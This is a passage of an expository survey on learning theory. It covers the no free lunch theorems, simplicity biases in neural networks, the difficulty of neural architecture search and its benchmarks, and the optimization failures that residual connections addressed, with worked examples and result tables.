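David Wolpert published the theorem for supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, in 1996. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. There are finitely many possible inputs and $k$ classes. A learner sees the correct class of some inputs and has to predict the class of all the others. Its average error on those unseen inputs is

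$$\frac{k-1}{k},$$

whatever the learner and whichever inputs it saw, provided that the average gives every possible target the same weight. With two classes this is 50%, so no learner does better than tossing a coin.

With three bits there are only eight inputs, few enough to check the theorem by hand. Suppose the learner has seen that 000 and 011 have label 0 and that 001, 010 and 100 have label 1, which agrees with parity. The unseen inputs 101, 110 and 111 can be labelled in eight ways. The table counts the correct predictions for three rules. Parity predicts 0, 0, 1, the opposite of parity predicts 1, 1, 0, and the majority rule always predicts 1, the most common label so far.

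| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Parity | Opposite of parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other rule would also average 1.5. Whatever it predicts for 101, the prediction matches four of the eight rows, and the same is true for 110 and 111. The five known labels don't help, because all eight rows are compatible with them and equally likely.

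The tie depends on counting errors only on unseen inputs. If seen inputs count too, a rule that remembers its examples gets 6.5 of 8 right on average, and a rule that ignores them gets 4. The tie also depends on how errors are scored. Under squared error, always answering ½ gives an error of 0.25 per unseen input, while any rule that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, acknowledges that some loss functions allow such exceptions.

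The equal weights matter most. Wolpert shows that a learner's expected performance is an inner product of two lists, one describing the learner and the other giving the probability of each target. In the example, the expected number of correct predictions is

$$\sum_{c} P(c)\, R(c),$$

where $c$ runs over the eight rows, $P(c)$ is the probability of a row and $R(c)$ is the rule's score in it. If the parity row has probability ½ and the other seven share the rest equally, parity scores 2.14 of 3 and its opposite scores 0.86.

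But unequal weights alone are not enough to make one rule better than another on average. Suppose that only the parity row and its opposite, 1, 1, 0, are possible, each with probability ½. Every rule still averages 1.5 correct predictions, because each prediction is right in one row and wrong in the other. Wolpert therefore insists that knowing real targets are unevenly distributed is not enough to favour a method. One must also say how they are distributed and show that the method suits that distribution.

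### Choosing a method by testing it

An engineer with several candidate architectures usually compares them on examples held back from training. Cross-validation does this repeatedly, holding back a different part of the data each time, and picks the candidate with the lowest error. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the highest error. Both procedures turn a training set into predictions, so both are learning methods and the theorem applies to them. The two work equally well when averaged evenly over all targets.

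Wolpert doesn't recommend doing so. He makes the comparison to show that trust in held-back data rests on an assumption about how real targets relate to the candidates, and that nobody has formally stated this assumption. The theorem also allows one method to beat another by some margin on certain targets and never lose by that margin on any target, a difference that an average hides. Wolpert speculates that comparisons of this kind might one day justify cross-validation.

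### Two other theorems with the same name

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a no free lunch theorem for search. A search method evaluates an unknown function at one point after another, looking for a good value. Averaged over all functions on a finite set, all methods that never repeat a point do equally well after the same number of evaluations. For example, if there are three points with values of 0 or 1 and the goal is to find a 1, every such method succeeds within two evaluations for six of the eight possible functions. For the other two, both evaluated points are 0. Automated architecture search is a search of this kind, with architectures as the points and their measured errors as the values.

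Another version comes from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, and Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof of it. For every learner, and every number of examples $m$ below half the number of inputs, there is a target on which this learner often fails and another learner makes no errors. The statement doesn't mention an average, but the proof uses one:

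1. Take $2m$ equally likely inputs and consider all possible labellings of them.
2. The learner sees at most $m$ of these inputs. On the others, which make up at least half, its error averages 50%. Its error over all $2m$ inputs therefore averages at least 25%.
3. So there is at least one labelling on which its expected error is 25% or more. On that labelling, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, since otherwise the expected error would be lower.

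A learner that ignores the data and always outputs this particular labelling makes no errors on it. Different learners fail on different labellings, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any of these labellings matters in practice. Sutherland's remark that the full family of networks can't be learned in Valiant's sense rests on the same argument.

Large parities pose a different problem, because the training examples determine the answer but gradient descent fails to compute it. In the no free lunch theorems, the examples don't determine the answer, so unlimited computation wouldn't help. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, a learner that can represent and fit every labelling has only estimation error here. The supervised theorems therefore concern whether a network is right on new cases, not why training fails to find weights that fit the examples.

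### Almost no labelling has a small network

An even average over targets also makes small networks very rare. With 20 binary inputs there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible inputs, and a labelling takes one bit for each. A fixed architecture with $W$ weights of 32 bits has at most $2^{32W}$ settings, so it can produce at most that many labellings. To produce all of them it needs

$$32\,W \ge 1{,}048{,}576, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W \ge 32{,}768.$$

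With one weight fewer, the network can produce at most one in every $2^{32}$ labellings (about four billion). Choosing a different architecture for each labelling saves only about 31 weights if 1,000 bits are enough to describe the architecture.

Allowing some errors reduces the number of weights needed, because one network can then serve for many similar labellings. But for almost every labelling, the network still needs about 17,400 weights if it is allowed to mislabel a tenth of all inputs, and about 6,200 if it is allowed to mislabel a quarter.

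These counts assume 32-bit weights. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2017), in *Probabilistic lower bounds for approximation by shallow perceptron networks*, prove a bound that holds for weights of any precision. Their networks have one hidden layer of $n$ threshold units. On $m$ points in $d$ dimensions, almost every labelling differs from the best such network on at least a quarter of the points whenever

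$$n \le \frac{m}{24\,(d+2)\ln m}.$$

For 20 binary inputs, this covers networks with up to 143 hidden units. Many different settings of the weights give the same answers on all the points, so 143 units can produce at most about $2^{74{,}000}$ labellings. The chance that a random labelling agrees with a given one of these on more than three quarters of the inputs is at most about $2^{-94{,}500}$. Multiplying these bounds gives a chance below $2^{-20{,}000}$ that it agrees that closely with any of them.

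With 100 binary inputs, the same condition covers networks with up to about $7 \times 10^{24}$ units. Kůrková and Sanguineti show that $m$ units are enough to reproduce any labelling of $m$ points exactly, so about a million units are enough for 20 binary inputs.

Almost every labelling is therefore hard for a small network, but hard ones are difficult to write down. Kůrková (2015), in *Limitations of One-Hidden-Layer Perceptron Networks*, compares this to coding theory, where almost every code is good but nobody has found a procedure for constructing good ones. Kůrková gives one function that is hard for a single hidden layer. It splits 100 bits into two halves and returns the parity of the number of positions where both halves have a 1. With one hidden layer of threshold units, the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least $2^{25}/50$, or about 671,000, so the network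 needs either very many units or very large weights.

A small network with two hidden layers of 50 units each can compute even this specially constructed function. The first layer detects the positions where both bits are 1, and the second computes whether the number of those positions is odd or even. Kůrková warns that practical targets, such as the colours of pixels in a photograph, may also be very far from evenly distributed.

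So the no free lunch theorem can't explain why nobody finds a small network that is known to exist. The theorem averages evenly over all labellings, and almost none of them can be represented by a small network. Assuming that a small network exists rules out most labellings, so the even average no longer applies.

Once a small network does exist, a moderate number of examples can be enough. By a classical bound, a learner that chooses among $N$ candidates and fits $M$ random examples perfectly has, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, an error of at most

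$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{M}.$$

An architecture with 100 weights of 32 bits can represent at most $2^{3200}$ functions. If the target is one of them, about 44,500 examples are enough for any weights that fit the examples to have an error of at most 5%, with 99% probability. The learner still has to find such weights, and Blum and Rivest's theorem shows this step can be intractable.

### How the theorem became linked to universal approximation

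Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville discuss the universal approximation and no free lunch theorems together in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). They write that a large enough network can represent any function we want to learn, but learning can still fail because the optimization algorithm may not find the right weights, or because training may choose the wrong function through overfitting. They then cite the no free lunch theorem and add that no universal procedure can pick, from a training set alone, a function that will be right on new inputs. They conclude that a single layer "may be infeasibly large and may fail to learn and generalize correctly".

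This separates failures of optimization from failures on new cases. The textbook describes deep learning as based on the view that very general preferences among functions may work for a wide range of tasks, including all the intellectual tasks people can do. It does not conclude that each problem needs its own method.

In *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*, Maier, Köstler and colleagues (2021) combine the two theorems with the trade-off between bias (systematic error) and variance (sensitivity to the particular training set). They draw the stronger conclusion that only prior knowledge of the target can reduce both. They say the universal approximation theorem shows that one hidden layer can "learn" any continuous function, but it shows only that such a layer can represent the function. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this slip.

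In medical imaging, Maier and colleagues recommend building what is already known, such as the geometry of a scanner, into the network as fixed operations, which leaves fewer weights to train. They also report the opposing view of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that general methods overtake such hybrids once enough computing power is available. The no free lunch theorem can't settle this disagreement, because general networks have an inductive bias too. How specific the bias should be depends on the problems people face.

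Together, the two theorems show that universality alone can't explain why neural networks succeed. Universality holds for every target, so an explanation based on it alone would also predict success on random labellings, where every method averages 50%. Other methods, such as a lookup table on a fine enough grid, are also universal, and many of them work much less well in practice. To explain why neural networks succeed, we need to know what real targets are like and why training tends to find functions of that kind. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* makes a similar point about network size, since estimating how many weights a network needs also requires assumptions about the target.

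### Evidence that real targets are simple

Lattimore and Hutter argue that simple targets should get more weight in the average than complex ones. If all futures were equally likely, a sky that had been blue for 1,000 years would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million ones has a short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs one about a million bits long.

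They prove that some learner beats 50% under this weighting. It predicts 1 everywhere if all the labels it has seen are 1, and otherwise does at least as well as chance. They call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They also propose a better learner, which picks the simplest labelling that fits the examples. It does well on simple targets if the training inputs are well chosen.

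Their example has 16 inputs of four bits, labelled by the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight inputs that start with 0, the simplest fit labels every input 0, which is wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training inputs at random makes such a sample unlikely. Nobody can run the learner exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, connect simplicity to learning through compression. A classifier that predicts labels well also gives a short description of them, consisting of the classifier plus corrections. Random labels have no short description. For $n$ random labels from $C$ classes, Goldblum and colleagues therefore prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ has a cross-entropy loss of at least

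$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big),$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of the classifier's shortest program and $c$ is a constant. Uniform guessing has a loss of $\ln C$. On a million random two-class labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can improve on guessing by only about 1%.

Real data, unlike random labellings, can usually be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, compared with 837 MB after shuffling it. They also used trained networks to compress labels, rather than inputs such as reviews. Even counting the bits for the network itself, the labels of most of their data sets took far less space than random labels would. They then turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column and gave them to a small convolutional network. It predicted well, although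 neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other.

Their evidence from untrained language models is weaker. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits with each of several versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The average complexity was about 98.0 for sequences from untrained models and between 46 and 61 for those from trained models, compared with 98.36 for uniformly random sequences. The difference between untrained models and random sequences is statistically clear but very small. In this test, most of the preference for simplicity came from training on text.

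In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) test the idea more directly by varying the strength of the bias. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units on yes-or-no functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs and stopping once the network fitted all 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit each training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

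Mingard and colleagues measured a target's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 labels. Networks with a standard spread of starting weights did well on simple targets, but the same architecture did significantly worse on them when the spread was eight times as large. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

They explain the difference by counting functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$, so ten more bits of complexity mean about 1,000 times as many functions. In the network with the smaller starting weights, the probability that random weights produce a particular function falls by about the same factor, so they are about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. In the other network, the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many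 complex functions that random weights still usually produce one of them.

Both versions have the same architecture, so this experiment also shows that the inductive bias depends on the starting weights as well as the architecture. An engineer can therefore change the bias without changing the architecture.

### Whether simplicity is itself an assumption

Wolpert replies that arguments from Kolmogorov complexity assume a distribution of targets that favours short programs. Under that assumption, some learners are better than others, which is consistent with the theorem. Wolpert uses the even average over targets to show what a method's success depends on, and doesn't claim that real targets are evenly distributed.

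Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem too, but argue that it should play no part in discussions of inductive bias because its assumptions are unlike the real world. Their evidence is strong for the data sets they tested, but expecting future data sets to be similar is an inference from seen to unseen cases, which raises the philosophical problem of induction. They concede that nobody can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real-world data sets.

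Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, offer a way to reconcile the theorem with learning theory. The theorem assumes that a learning algorithm takes only data as input, so any bias must be built into the algorithm and needs justification. They argue that many standard algorithms also take a model, meaning a set of candidate functions. Learning theory can justify such an algorithm relative to the model, for instance by proving that it finds nearly the best function in the set. The engineer must separately judge whether the model suits the problem.

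A function can also be simple in Kolmogorov's sense, meaning that a short program computes it, and still be hard for neural networks to learn. The parity of 1,000 bits takes one line of code, and Lattimore and Hutter's idealized learner would favour it, but gradient descent on ordinary networks fails to learn it. Decryption with a fixed key also has a short program, and no efficient method can learn it if the encryption is secure. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can't carry out many simple algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation for each input.

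### One architecture or many

Some assumption about the target is necessary, but it can be broad enough to cover many problems. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a large transformer for images. They combined the two networks' outputs in a weighted sum and added a penalty on the transformer's weight, so that training would favour the smaller network whenever it fitted the data. The table gives accuracy on new images.

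| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and came within about three percentage points of it on CIFAR-100. A similar combination with another transformer, Swin-B, came within half a point of the better network on all three. A single design therefore worked for both small and large data sets, although all three consist of photographs. Architecture still matters a great deal on a given data set, since the separate networks differed by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

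Testing many architectures on held-back data is also statistically safer than it may seem. Suppose an engineer compares 100 million trained networks on 20,000 examples. With 99% probability, the winner's true error exceeds its measured error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^8 + \ln 100}{2 \times 20{,}000}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues state a looser figure of 3.4. The guarantee holds for every target, but it only makes the measured error trustworthy. It doesn't ensure that any of the candidates is good, and on random labels nearly all of them would score close to 50%.

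Wolpert objects that bounds of this type fix the target and average over possible data sets, whereas an engineer has one data set and doesn't know the target. Under the even average, a network that scored well on the held-back examples did so by luck and would still average 50% on unseen inputs. But on random labels, the chance that any of 100 million networks gets at least 60% of the 20,000 examples right is below $10^{-165}$. An engineer who sees such a score, and who gave structured targets even a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, has overwhelming reason to reject the even average.

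If all labellings were equally likely, every architecture would have the same expected error on unseen inputs, so architecture search would be pointless rather than hard. Searching is worthwhile only because architectures differ in their error on real targets, so its difficulty must have other causes, such as the computation needed to train each candidate.

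## Automated architecture search: how hard it is and why

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout. A program proposes a layout, trains a network with it, measures its accuracy on held-back examples, and uses the result to choose the next one. Experiments on real searches, rather than the no free lunch theorem, explain much of why this is difficult.

### The parts of a search

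*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of layouts the program may propose, the search strategy is the rule for choosing the next one, and the performance estimation strategy is how that layout is scored.

People choose the search space, often by fixing a skeleton that repeats one small building block, called a cell, and searching only for the cell. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines a small space of this kind, in which each cell has four nodes and six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: a convolution of one of two sizes, an average over neighbouring positions, a plain copy, or nothing. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ layouts, and the skeleton repeats the chosen cell 15 times.

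### Zoph and Le's search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) revived interest in the field. It used a second neural network, the controller, to propose layouts, and applied this search to the photographs of CIFAR-10. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chose which earlier layers to connect to the current one. The filter choices alone give 64 combinations per layer, so 15 layers allow $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, layouts.

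Each proposed network trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 images. Its reward $R$ was the cube of its best accuracy on 5,000 other images during the last five epochs. The controller's own weights then moved in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t} \nabla \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\,(R_k - b),$$

where $m$ is the number of layouts in a batch, $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the choices that make up layout $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Choices that led to better results than usual became more probable. The method is indirect because a choice between, say, 5 and 7 has no gradient.

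The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that it took two weeks, which is 11,200 GPU-days.

The best layout the search found had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65% and increased the network to 37.4 million weights. The best hand-designed network in their comparison had an error of 3.46% with 25.6 million weights. The search therefore came close to the accuracy of human designs but did not find a smaller network.

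### Sharing weights among candidates

Training every candidate from scratch took most of the computation. Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS) reduced this by building one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. Each training step switches on one candidate and updates its weights, which other candidates then reuse. To score a candidate, the program switches on its part of the large network and measures its accuracy without further training.

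DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) uses a weighted mixture of all the operations at each place in the network. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture weights, and the final layout keeps only the operation with the largest weight there.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) estimated how long it takes to score one layout on CIFAR-10. Full training took 4 GPU-hours. Stopping unpromising layouts early reduced the average to 19 minutes, and sharing weights reduced it to 0.8 minutes.

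### Comparisons with random layouts

A search strategy is useful only if it does better than chance. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two baselines for testing this, random sampling, which draws one layout and returns it, and random search, which draws many, scores them and returns the best. A method that can't beat random sampling gains nothing from searching, and one that beats it but not random search gains nothing from its rule for proposing layouts.

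Zoph and Le reported that their controller beat random search on a language task. Later comparisons were often less thorough. The original CIFAR-10 tests compared ENAS with only one random layout and DARTS with only 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget similar to that of DARTS. Their early-stopping version tried more than 700 random layouts by training many of them briefly, keeping the best quarter, training those four times as long, and repeating this up to 300 epochs.

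| Method | GPU-days | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline, 24 layouts | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

DARTS still came first, but its lead was much smaller than its lead over the earlier baseline. Random search with shared weights reached 2.85% in the best of six runs and averaged 2.92%.

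Even a single random layout does well in these spaces. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each of four search methods ten times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy ranged from 95.99% to 96.86% across the four methods, compared with 96.48% for random sampling.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image data sets. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and data set, the architectures found by the search were worse on average than random ones. Only one method, PDARTS, did better than random sampling on all five.

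They also trained 214 random layouts from the DARTS search space, all of which had accuracies between 96.18% and 97.56%. Changing the training recipe for a set of layouts moved their accuracy by more than three percentage points, while replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor set lowered the accuracies by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the skeleton and the training recipe, which people had chosen before any search began.

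Search helps more in other spaces. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tested progressively larger spaces on ImageNet and on COCO, an object-detection data set. They found that weight sharing substantially outperformed random search on some large, realistic tasks.

### Tables that cover a whole search space

One can find out how rare good layouts are by training all of them. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) did this for cells with up to seven nodes, up to nine connections and a choice of three operations, which gives about 423,000 layouts. They trained each one three times at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, which took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A search method can now look up a layout's accuracy in their table instead of training it.

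Most of the layouts reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they differ mainly in how well they do on new ones. More than half exceeded 90% on new images. The best averaged 94.32%, compared with 93.12% for a cell modelled on ResNet, a standard hand-designed network. Only 11 other layouts scored so close to the best that the difference could easily be chance.

How many random draws does it take to find a good layout? If a share $p$ of the layouts is adequate, $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find an adequate one with 95% probability, we therefore need

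$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives $n \ge 298.07$, so 299 draws are enough. The table applies the formula to the NAS-Bench-101 layouts.

| What counts as adequate | Share of layouts | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% accuracy | over one half | at most 5 |
| Among the best 1% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| As good as the best, within chance | 12 in about 423,000 | about 106,000 |

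The formula doesn't include the total number of layouts, so random search is no harder in a space of $10^{27}$ layouts than in one of 15,625 if the same share of them is adequate. The difficulty depends on how good a layout the engineer requires and how much computation each draw takes. At Li and Talwalkar's rates, 299 draws take about 50 GPU-days with full training, four GPU-days with early stopping and four GPU-hours with shared weights.

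A better rule for proposing layouts also helps. Ying and colleagues tested regularized evolution, which keeps a population of layouts, makes small changes to good ones and discards the oldest. It began to outperform random search after about 25 layouts, and it reached random search's final accuracy about five times faster.

Evolutionary search works here because similar layouts have similar accuracies. This similarity persists up to about six edits, where each edit changes one operation or adds or removes one connection. About 35% of the space lies within six edits of one of the 12 best layouts, so a search that improves its layout step by step often starts close enough to reach one.

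Ying and colleagues used only one data set and one training recipe. Dong and Yang trained their 15,625 layouts on three data sets, and *NATS-Bench* (2020) added a set of layouts that differ in layer width. Researchers still use such tables. *From Regression to Inference* (2026), for example, relies on both NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201.

### Why scores mislead

Drawing an adequate layout doesn't help if the search can't identify it from the scores. Researchers measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

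Rankings of layouts are noisy even after full training. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random layouts twice, changing only the random seed, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48. This means about 74% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance.

Noise also makes the top-scoring layout look better than it is. If the noise and the true differences are both roughly normal, a tau of 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between scores from two training runs. The best of the 214 random layouts scored 0.53 points above the average, so its expected lead after retraining is about 0.36 points.

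Stopping training early can also change how layouts rank. Li and Talwalkar tracked the layouts from four DARTS runs. The layout with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600, and the one with the lowest error after 600 had been third at 100. Short training is a more reliable guide to ranking in some other search spaces. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.90 between short and longer training for networks that label every pixel of an image.

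Shared weights gave the least reliable scores. Yu and colleagues compared rankings from shared weights with those from separate training. In the NAS-Bench-101 space, tau averaged 0.195, which means only about 60% of pairs were in the right order. In a space of 32 language-model layouts, tau was −0.004, no better than chance.

They then repeated two of the searches, using the accuracies in the NAS-Bench-101 table as scores and keeping the rules for proposing layouts essentially unchanged.

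| Method | Best rank in ten runs, shared weights | Best rank in ten runs, scores from the table |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 96,939 | 4,610 |
| NAO | 19,552 | 3,543 |

ENAS's layout had only a 7% chance of beating all of ten random draws when ENAS used shared weights, but a 90% chance when it used the table. For NAO, which predicts accuracies with a separate model, the chance rose from 62% to 92%. The poor results in this space were thus largely due to the scoring.

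### What the no free lunch theorem explains

The no free lunch theorem for search averages evenly over all ways of assigning scores to layouts. For NAS-Bench-101, this is like shuffling the 423,000 accuracies at random among the layouts.

The shuffled table contains the same accuracies as before, so 299 random draws still have a 95% chance of including a layout from the best 1%. But a layout's accuracy no longer helps predict the accuracy of similar layouts, so evolutionary search loses its fivefold advantage. Averaged over all shuffles, no method beats random search.

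So the theorem implies that a search method's advantage must come from structure in the problem, which here is the similarity between neighbouring layouts. It doesn't explain why the search is hard, because random search is equally hard before and after the shuffle. The theorem also has no bearing on the computation needed to train a network, the noise in its score or the errors that shared weights introduce.

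The need for structure matters when researchers apply a method to a new problem. Yang and colleagues found that the better methods performed consistently well on CIFAR-10 but had mixed results on other data sets. They suggest that researchers had tuned the methods' settings on CIFAR-10 and that those settings may not carry over.

A competition held in 2019 and 2020 tested whether one program could handle many kinds of data. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes this aim as "in defiance of" the no free lunch theorems. In the final round, each program had to learn without human help from ten unfamiliar data sets of images, video, sound, text or tables.

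The limit for each data set was 20 minutes on one GPU. The scoring rewarded speed, giving half the weight to roughly the first three and a half minutes. Liu and colleagues report that these constraints ruled out architecture search. Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping method, on the same type of GPU, would have evaluated about one architecture in that time.

The winners instead took networks that others had trained on similar data and adjusted the weights. All top nine teams wrote separate instructions for each type of data. Their programs relied on prior knowledge about images, speech and text, so they didn't contradict the theorem.

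### Searches run by language models

An ordinary search is limited to the layouts in the space people have defined for it, whereas a language model can go outside that space by writing the code for a new architecture directly. Most earlier work used the language model within the search itself, to propose changes to candidates.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives it the job of designing the search space:

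1. A language model proposes architectures and training recipes, summarizes the results of each round, and continues until they stop improving.
2. The method divides the resulting architecture into slots and provides several alternatives for each slot. This defines a search space for the particular task.
3. An ordinary method, such as random search or evolution, looks for the best combination.

A few hundred random draws from any search space, good or bad, will probably include one of its best 1% of architectures, so the quality of the space matters a great deal. The language model now chooses the space, which people used to do. Agents have also begun to work on architectures over longer periods, as in the case study *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026).

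The result of a search also depends on how it scores networks. Zoph and Le scored them only on accuracy on held-out data, so their score did not favour small networks. Other searches also consider the resources a network needs. NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 list the number of weights in every network, so a search can look for the most accurate layout within a size limit.

To find the smallest adequate network, an engineer would have to fix the required accuracy and then show that every smaller layout falls short of it. This is a simple lookup with a complete table of each layout's accuracy, but *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* estimates that training every layout in NAS-Bench-101 once would take about 25 TPU-years.

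Outside such tables, a failed training run doesn't prove that a layout is too small, as the XOR experiments showed. The NP-completeness results also make it unlikely that any efficient method always finds the smallest network.

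## A deeper network that trained worse: how the causes of failure are told apart

An architecture search can find that one layout does better than another without revealing why. The reason matters because a poorly optimized network needs a different remedy from one that lacks data. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) isolated one cause unusually well. They trained plain convolutional networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, and the 56-layer network ended with a higher training error than the 20-layer one.

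### Why the cause had to be optimization

A lack of capacity can't explain this. Take the trained 20-layer network and insert 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged. A ReLU layer can do this, because the numbers it receives from the previous ReLU layer are never negative. Each unit puts weight 1 on the matching unit below and weight 0 on the rest. The result is a 56-layer network with the same outputs as the 20-layer one. If $\hat E$ is the training error, then

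$$\min_w \hat E_{56}(w) \;\le\; \hat E_{56}(\text{copy}) \;=\; \hat E_{20} \;<\; \hat E_{56}(\text{trained}).$$

So the 56-layer architecture had weights at least as good as the shallow network's, and training missed them.

Overfitting can't explain it either, because the 56-layer network was already worse on the training examples. That leaves optimization error.

The argument doesn't explain why optimization failed. A common explanation was vanishing gradients, which shrink as they pass back through many layers until the early layers hardly change. But He and colleagues used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs during training, and checked that the gradients had a healthy size. Training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly and left the reason open.

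### Shortcut connections

Their remedy was to add the input of every pair of layers to its output. If the pair computes $F(x)$, the block returns

$$y = x + F(x).$$

A plain layer needs a precise pattern of ones and zeros in its weights to pass its input on unchanged, while a residual block only needs weights of zero. The residual block's layers have to learn only the difference, or residual, between the input $x$ and the desired output. The connections that carry $x$ forward added no weights in this comparison, so the plain and residual networks were the same size. The table gives their error on ImageNet's validation images.

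| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers, though training converged faster. They lowered the final error by 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers and also reduced the training error, as expected if the problem was optimization.

On CIFAR-10, test error fell from 8.75% with 20 residual layers to 6.43% with 110, then rose to 7.93% with 1,202. The 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1%, so this was not the original problem of a deeper network that trained worse. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore attributed its higher test error to overfitting, since it had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

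Residual connections may not remove the optimization problem completely. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original design reached a worse training loss with 1,001 layers than with 164, and that networks of 2,000 layers or more did not begin to converge. A modified design kept improving up to 3,002 layers. Training loss can get worse while nearly every training image is still classified correctly, so the worse loss doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result.

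### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) produced the opposite pattern in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing their settings. The table shows results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random image cropping.

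| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

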